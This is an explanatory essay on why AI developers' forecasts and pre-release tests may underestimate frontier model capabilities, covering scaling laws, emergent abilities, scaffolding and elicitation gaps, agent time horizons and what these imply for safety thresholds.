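# Why AI developers may underpredict capability gains, and what follows for safety thresholds

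## What is predicted, what is measured and what is reached later

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write text and computer code, and increasingly they operate software for users. For each new model, developers must decide how tightly to secure it, who may use it and which requests it should refuse. They base these decisions partly on forecasts of what the next model will be able to do and partly on tests of the model they already have.

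Both estimates can be too low. Training with more computing power can produce abilities that nobody forecast, and a released model can improve without retraining when other people build better software around it or let it run for longer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and escape detection, and noted that users had already drawn out abilities that the models' developers did not expect.

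### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The network is a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, known as weights, are numbers that the training procedure adjusts whenever the network makes a mistake. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). "Compute" usually refers both to these computing resources and to the number of calculations the chips perform.

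The basic measure of a language model's progress during pretraining is training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Suppose the next word in a training text is "harbour". If the model gave "harbour" a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11. Training loss is the average of these losses over a great many pieces of text, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers can forecast it fairly well from the amount of compute, using fitted formulas known as scaling laws, but they cannot tell from a loss figure whether the model will be able to find a security flaw in a web server.

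In post-training, the second stage, the developer refines the model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). This takes less compute than pretraining but much more human labour.

People usually use a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself. Some sources call this a harness. Suppose someone asks a model to repair a fault in a program. Without a scaffold, the model reads the request and writes one answer, and if it has misremembered the name of a function, the repair fails. With a scaffold, the same model, with unchanged weights, can open the program in a code editor, change it, run its tests, read the error messages and try again, up to twenty times.

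If the model repairs a given fault one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the test results show which one to keep. Real attempts are not independent, though. A model that always repairs one fault in ten and never repairs the other nine also scores 10% on a single try. Twenty identical tries would leave its score at 10%, although error messages might help it with the other nine faults. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the task and on how good the checks are, and can't be calculated from the one-try score alone.

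Improvements of this sort have become a larger part of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, although larger pretraining runs continue to help. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers and better fine-tuning data. It compared them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement on a task, and found that the fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Few organisations could have produced GPT-4, which took an estimated $50 million of compute to train, but a great many can afford to build something around an existing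 model.

### Three quantities and two gaps

It follows that "what the model can do" has at least three meanings, each belonging to a different moment:

- The predicted ability is what the developer expects, before training, that the model will score on some set of tasks.
- The measured ability is what testers get from the finished model before its release.
- The reached ability is the best that anyone has got from the same model by some later date.

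These figures mean little unless the conditions behind them are also reported. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds and tools among the methods of elicitation, and adds that testers should extrapolate to the resources of the people they are worried about.

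In a hypothetical example, the developer of a model called Heron has a test of 100 tasks, each of which requires breaking into a simulated computer network.

| Quantity | Date | Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ability | January, before training | Developer's scaffold, one attempt per task | 20 |
| Measured ability | August, before release | Developer's scaffold, one attempt per task | 32 |
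| Reached ability | June of the next year | An outside team's scaffold, twenty attempts per task | 55 |

The forecast error is the measured ability minus the predicted ability, or 32 − 20 = 12 tasks. It is positive because the prediction was too low. The elicitation gap is the ability reached later minus the measured ability, or 55 − 32 = 23 tasks. Together they make up the 35 tasks between the first estimate and the last result. Only the 12 tasks reflect bad forecasting, because the forecasters were predicting the in-house score. A fair test of a forecast keeps the scaffold, the number of attempts and the grading fixed.

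A forecast error can be positive or negative, but the elicitation gap cannot really be negative, because anyone who tests the model later can repeat the developer's set-up and get roughly the same score. Luck and changes to the test aside, the best result so far can only stay the same or rise. If Heron's developer had predicted 45, the forecast error would have been −13, and the elicitation gap would still have been 23. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, which a third party with a better scaffold, more compute or different intuitions about the model can exceed. Heron's 55 is also a lower bound, since it is only the best result by June.

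"Anyone" must be narrowed to be useful for safety decisions. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a fixed model gains ability: more compute at run time, better systems built around it, and access to restricted assets such as classified data on software vulnerabilities. Testers can reduce later gains from the first two by working harder, but they can do little about the third because they do not hold the assets. Goemans and colleagues also note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model can do. For Heron, that might mean asking what a small criminal group could reach within a year, which could well be less than 55.

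The underlying model still limits what any scaffold or longer run can achieve, so all of this may matter less than it seems. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but they argue that cheap enhancements let more people reach a dangerous level, even if the best models still set the maximum. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the gap typically is, which only experiments on fixed models can settle.

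A test score can also overstate a model's practical ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems do well on tests but worse in practical use, for instance because the test questions were in the training data or because a multiple-choice format allowed shortcuts. Heron's 32 could therefore overstate how well the model would do against a real company's network and also understate the best score obtainable on the test. These errors concern different quantities, so they don't cancel out.

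### Tests and thresholds

Heron's test is a dangerous-capability test, which evaluates whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to assist a cyberattack or help produce a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting rules "if-then commitments". Under one such commitment, for example, a developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon.

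Suppose Heron's threshold is 50 tasks. With a prediction of 20, the developer had no reason to begin work on stronger safeguards in January, and with a score of 32, it had no reason to hold the model back in August. By the following June the model was above the threshold, although neither the weights nor the threshold had changed.

Thresholds usually concern what people could do with a model, but a test records only what the testers managed to do with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as one that, "with the right tools and access", needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks. A high score can establish that a model has reached such a level, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. Song, Xue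 and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out the possibility that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

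### Why an underestimate usually costs more

If an estimate is too high, the developer builds safeguards that the model does not need. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company which delays a release for further testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and that measures taken on thin evidence can prove ineffective or even harmful. Unneeded restrictions also hurt legitimate users, especially researchers with small budgets who rely on freely available models. Most of this harm stops, however, once the developer notices the mistake and relaxes the restrictions.

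An underestimate is harder to reverse, partly because safeguards take time to build. A coordinated effort can make some security improvements quickly, but Bengio and colleagues expect others, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, to take years. A developer that learns it needs better protection only when the need is immediate may have to stop work while it catches up. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level, for example, it strengthened its safeguards and paused noncompliant internal workloads until it could bring them into line.

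The other reason is that some releases are permanent. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it unmonitored. Hosting sites can take down their own copies, which deters casual users, but not the copies people have already saved. Customers reach a closed model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can still monitor use, tighten safeguards or withdraw access. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore argues that thorough elicitation before release matters most when the developer will have no control afterwards. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them.

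The probability of danger at which a developer should add safeguards depends on the relative losses from adding them unnecessarily and from lacking them when they are needed. Let C be the loss from safeguards that prove unnecessary, L the loss from lacking safeguards that prove necessary, and p the probability that the model is, or will become, dangerous enough to need them. Adding the safeguards is the better choice when (1 − p)C is less than pL, or p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is 19 times C, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. If the developer can correct the error quickly, so that L is only three times C, the cut-off rises to 25%. (The figures are invented, and real values of L are very hard to estimate.) Safety margins, which require safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, are based on the same reasoning.

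A developer can report its honest forecast that Heron will probably score 20 and still prepare for a score of 50. If it raised the forecast to be cautious, it could not learn afterwards whether its forecasting method was any good.

### Hard to predict, or predicted too low

Low estimates deserve attention because they do more harm than high ones, but that does not mean they are more common. The difficulty of predicting AI progress is not evidence that they are more common either, because difficulty alone produces errors in both directions.

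Four forecasts with errors of +15, −14, +12 and −13 tasks are poor, but their average error is zero, so they don't lean high or low. Four forecasts with errors of +4, +5, +3 and +4 are far more accurate, but all are too low. The second forecaster could fix most of the problem by adding four tasks to the next prediction. The first would gain nothing from such a correction and would need a wider range around each estimate instead.

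Forecasts can be too low on average even when most of them are too high. If results differ from five forecasts by −3, −2, −3, −2 and +30, the average difference is +4, although four of the forecasts were too high. Counting only how many were too high or too low would suggest that forecasters tend to overestimate. For safety, the +30 error probably matters more than the other four together, because it is the one most likely to let a model pass a threshold unnoticed. Checking forecasts therefore means looking at both the direction of the typical error and the size of the worst ones.

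Few would dispute the direction of the elicitation gap, since later users can always start from what the testers did. Evidence is needed on its size, how quickly it opens up after release, and whether it is large enough to take a model over a threshold that it seemed to be safely below. The direction of forecast errors is an open question. Stories of surprising leaps cannot answer it, because people tell them far more often than they report a model that did slightly worse than expected. A set of predictions written down before the results were known could answer it, provided the set includes the ones that came out too high.

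## How steady gains in training loss can produce sudden gains in ability

A new model can surprise its developer even when its training loss comes out exactly as predicted. The scaling laws behind such predictions give training loss L as a function of compute C, commonly in this form:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. Many names could follow "The winner was", for example, and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. The other term, aC^(−b), is the loss that more compute can remove. If C is measured in multiples of a reference run's compute, then a is that run's removable loss, and b sets how fast the removable loss shrinks as compute grows.

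Suppose E is 1.7, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3 (illustrative figures, not from a real model). The reference run ends with a loss of 2.5. Runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute end at about 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, because each tenfold increase halves the removable part. Developers estimate E, a and b from a series of small runs, then calculate the loss of a large one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that curves of this kind had held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. The formula assumes that the developer sticks to one recipe, since a different balance between model size and training data gives a different loss for the same compute.

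The loss falls smoothly along this curve, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before. Anyone who looked only at the loss would expect abilities to improve smoothly too, and more and more slowly.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, a loss of ℓ on a token corresponds to a probability of e^(−ℓ). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this link to show how a smooth loss curve can turn into a sharp curve for task scores. If an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

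| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.022 | 3.6 | 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 9.75 | 78% |

Each row has roughly half the loss of the row above. If the loss on these tokens fell with b at 0.3 and had no floor (a reasonable assumption for a sum with only one right answer), each row would take 10 to 16 times as much compute as the row above. The gains in the third column shrink from 2.4 more correct tokens to 2, then 1, then half a token. The last column barely rises at first, then climbs by 10, 24 and 25 percentage points.

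Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.6% of answers completely right has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so testers may well record that it cannot do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues give this limited resolution as a second reason why small models appear to lack an ability entirely.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned a method for long addition tends to get all the digits right, while one that hasn't tends to get several wrong. Because errors cluster in this way, the share of fully correct answers is higher than pⁿ and rises less steeply.

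Another difficulty is that the scaling law predicts a different loss from the one in the table. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that training loss averages over every token in every training document, while a task score depends on the loss for the right answer to a particular question.

### From single steps to long tasks

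The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability s, and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length ln 0.5 / ln s, which is about 69 steps when s is 0.99, 138 when it is 0.995 and 693 when it is 0.999. When s is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes this length about ten times greater.

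Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and then tested models on long tasks that required no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Accuracy then fell quickly, and even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a faultless run dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, even when both could do a single step.

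In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words to process in one go and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each had a constant error rate, those lengths would imply step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Those differences would hardly show in a test of single steps, yet GPT-5's longest list was eighteen times the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in practice, where there are many possible actions and more than one good plan.

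### When agents repair their mistakes

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, usually inside a scaffold. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Under Ord's model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 79% of twenty-minute ones. Its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, and its 99% horizon less than one minute.

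Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Agents, however, do notice and repair errors. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then end in failure, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its first-try accuracy hasn't changed. A forecaster who measured only first-try accuracy would underestimate this length by a factor of ten. The failure rate is constant in this example, but it varies when the chance of repair depends on how far the agent has got. In a programming task, for example, tests written in the first hour may catch mistakes made in the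 third.

METR's data gave some support to the objection. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model was much better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. They also found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three.

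A model's earlier errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did, and making the model larger did not fix this. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that errors in long repetitive tasks were not independent, and that accuracy could drop sharply at a characteristic length. A forecaster who assumed that the error rate from the first few steps of such a task would hold would overestimate how well the model would do on the whole task.

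Hamilton (2026) tried to measure how the failure rate changes during a task by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis. The curve's shape parameter shows whether failure becomes more or less likely over time. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean a falling one. Every model scored below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Hamilton suggested that humans are better at correcting errors, so someone who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later. The result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all.

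That conclusion may not hold either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves Hamilton fitted cannot show whether failure becomes less likely within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. As tasks get longer, the success rate falls steeply at first, then slowly once nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. The apparent failure rate drops from 5.5% per minute for the shortest tasks to about 1.5% at thirty minutes, even though the actual rate is constant within each task.

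Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao analyzed METR's records of such runs and found that they did not demonstrate a falling rate for any model. The records suggested a rising rate for five leading models in the older of two data releases, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis is a single-author preprint and rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that task difficulty is spread in the same way at every length. A direct test would need the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

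It is therefore unclear how to predict an agent's success on long tasks from its accuracy on short steps, and the answer matters a great deal at high reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues started the best-known argument about sudden gains. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to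 50 times as much did far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it before, by choosing a strict enough measure.

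Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide steady progress. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was improving while the scores were still near chance. But they argued that this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice with no intermediate steps. They also noted that they could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

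In a more direct challenge, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of text and compared them by training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval and two versions of a mathematics test), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to rise. That figure would be different with another mix of text or another way of splitting it into tokens. For MMLU and C-Eval, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option.

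Du and colleagues' results were less clear-cut on the Brier score, another continuous measure, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The score improved even before the turning point, but Du and colleagues argued that this need not mean any progress on the task. A simple calculation supports their argument. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model getting any better at picking the right answer.

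Scoring therefore explains many jumps but probably not all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even on continuous, internal measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to computer science, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack, and argues that nobody has shown that such a property must also be sudden or unpredictable. An ability can therefore be new in large models and still be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives an example on a very small scale. He trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting points, and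 tracked when each learned to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. The ability appeared abruptly, but an internal component it depends on formed about 975 training steps earlier, and the time at which that component formed predicted almost perfectly when the ability would appear. The best rule based on training loss gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe's method requires knowing in advance which component an ability depends on, and he claims only that it works for small models and abilities of that kind. It can also mislead, because the component can form without the ability. When he trained models on an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten models that he had prevented from acquiring the ability.

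The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem, because many dangerous tasks are themselves all-or-nothing. If an attack on a network requires ten steps, an intruder who gets only nine right does not get in. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed smoother measures make progress easier to predict, but never argued against using all-or-nothing measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a binary measure but gradually on a finer one. In practice, both measures are useful to someone defending a network, since the binary one shows whether an attack worked and the finer one might give some warning beforehand.

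However, a model that can do only eight of ten steps may be enough for a skilled attacker who can do the other two. The danger from people working with models may therefore start earlier and grow more smoothly than the danger from models acting alone.

### When the usual forecast comes out too low

None of this means that forecasts will necessarily tend to be too low. A forecaster might treat each row for the ten-token task in the table above as a new generation of model. Before each release, she assumes that the score will rise by as much as it did last time.

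| Per-token accuracy of the new model | Straight-line forecast | Actual score | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 11% | +10 |
| 0.90 | 21% | 35% | +14 |
| 0.95 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| 0.975 | 85% | 78% | −7 |

Her forecasts are too low while the curve bends upwards, about right in its middle stretch and too high once it begins to level off. A forecaster who had seen the early jumps and expected another from every new model would start forecasting too high sooner.

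A similar error occurred with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. According to Wei and colleagues, its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but far more training compute, later scored well above chance. The earlier models had been too small, though their flat results had looked like evidence of a permanent limit.

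A forecaster can avoid the straight-line mistake by predicting per-token or per-step accuracy and converting it into a task score, although only studies that predict large models' performance from small ones can show how well this works. Suppose he predicts an accuracy of 0.8 on a ten-step task, and so a score of 11%. If the true accuracy is 0.7, the model scores 3%, and if it is 0.9, the model scores 35%. He has no reason to guess too low more often than too high, but he misses by 24 points when he guesses too low and by 8 when he guesses too high. The theory explains why developers are surprised, and why the surprises can be larger when models do better than expected. It explains why forecasts would usually be too low only where forecasters have extended the flat early part of a curve in a straight line.

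## Studies that predict large models from small ones

To test a forecasting method, researchers fit a curve to small or early models, extend it to a larger or later one, and compare the forecast with that model's actual score. How much the test proves depends on how far they extended the curve. Many papers report only the size of the error, not whether the forecast was too high or too low, so readers can't tell whether forecasts tend to underpredict.

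### Early attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

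The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that an average based on the logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law in compute C, with constants α and k:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

In an invented example, this average is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the average by 0.7. With 1,000 times as much compute, the average falls to 2 × 0.7³, or 0.69, and the typical pass rate rises to about 50%.

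OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest. The only miss OpenAI singled out was on that group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. However, the method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so it leaves out the problems on which a sudden gain would be most surprising.

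The report also describes a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must use the odds to judge whether a bet was worth taking, ignoring how the bet turned out. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Extending the downward trend would have underpredicted GPT-4's performance, although OpenAI published no forecast for this task.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had already collected examples of abrupt gains. Besides GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, they described a series of Google models that write programs. The models' success rate hardly changed over a roughly hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled. They compared predicting such gains to predicting a single day's weather, which is harder than predicting seasonal averages. Because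 they chose these examples for their jumps in score, the examples don't measure forecast error.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen found that average scores were easier to predict than scores on single tasks. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts missed the average score on a set of hard tasks by about 6 percentage points, and scores on single tasks by about 18. A developer can therefore forecast a model's overall ability well but forecast a specific dangerous skill poorly.

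*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its flagship model's task scores in two steps. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² calculations and used them to predict how much probability the flagship would give to the right answers. It then converted that probability into a score using both the small models and older models trained with more compute, so only the first step was a long extrapolation. The flagship used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, 3,800 times as many as the largest small model, and its score on a set of school science questions was slightly above the forecast.

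### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

The Delphi models show the difference because separate teams have forecast their loss and their task scores. Delphi is a series of openly available models trained on a single recipe, with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ calculations. *Meta Models* (2026) predicted the loss of the larger Delphi models from runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ calculations. The prediction for the largest model, which used 333 times as much compute as the largest of those runs, was off by 0.032. This is equivalent to an error of about 3% in predicting the probability the model gives to a typical token.

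Task scores were much harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. A curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ calculations gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. The models trained with fewer than 10²² calculations all scored between 0.5% and 2%, so there was almost no trend in their scores to extrapolate from.

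The same weakness can produce forecasts that are far too high. A curve fitted to only the three smallest Delphi models overshot. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The curve forecast a score of nearly 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) identifies a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 5% and the best wrong option 4%, with the remaining probability spread over other text, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 20% and a wrong option 25%. Its loss on the correct option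 is lower than the small model's (1.6 rather than 3.0), but it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which can rise or fall as models grow.

Such problems are common. Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the difficulty of forecasting even the loss to how researchers train their small models. Every training run needs settings, such as how quickly the weights change, and small models are very sensitive to them. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64, they could see one but it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

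Larger models were easier to tune. The share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore distorts the losses of small models most, and it can make the forecast for a large model too good or too bad. If poor tuning adds 0.4 to the loss of the smallest model and 0.1 to the next, a straight line through the two is too steep and makes the large model look too good. If it adds 0.4 and 0.3, the line makes the large model look too bad. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, even when the scaling law holds.

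### Getting a signal from models that fail

If small models score zero on a test, researchers can make it easier in controlled steps. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this by giving the models hints. One method showed the model the first part of a worked solution, and another showed the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word the tested model wrote. Scores rose smoothly as the hints became stronger, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model.

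That regularity allowed them to fit one formula to both variables. In simplified form, the score is an S-shaped function of

β₁ × (logarithm of compute) + β₂ × (strength of hint) + β₃

The forecaster gives small models strong hints to estimate the shape of the curve and how much extra compute would raise the score as much as a given hint. The forecaster then predicts the large model's score by setting the hint to zero and the compute to the large model's level. For Delphi on GSM8K, the third method predicted the score to within 3 points using models with one thousandth of the compute. Across five model families and three tests, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

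The two simpler methods also show that the choice of method can determine whether a forecast is too low or too high. For Delphi, hiding words gave forecasts much too low beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and showing the first part of the solution gave forecasts much too high. Their average did well because the errors partly cancelled. All of these forecasts were for models that already existed, and the researchers could see the scores while choosing their formula. The approach requires a worked solution to every problem, and they have not yet tried it on tests of dangerous abilities. They suggest that for longer tasks the hint could be the first part of a successful attempt, which the model would then finish.

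Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on examples of the task itself, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than it otherwise would. By varying the number of examples and extrapolating back to none, they could predict when models without this extra training would acquire the ability. This worked for models with up to four times as much compute, a small increase that could still cover the step from one large training run to the next.

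Another option is to forecast only the tasks whose scores change predictably with scale. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) grouped test questions by how their difficulty changed with scale, forecast the groups with regular curves, and estimated the full score from those groups. The average error across eight tests was 1.55% for a model with 70 billion parameters, but the abstract does not state whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. Estimating the full score this way assumes that the irregular questions will keep their usual relation to the regular ones, an assumption that a sudden new ability would break.

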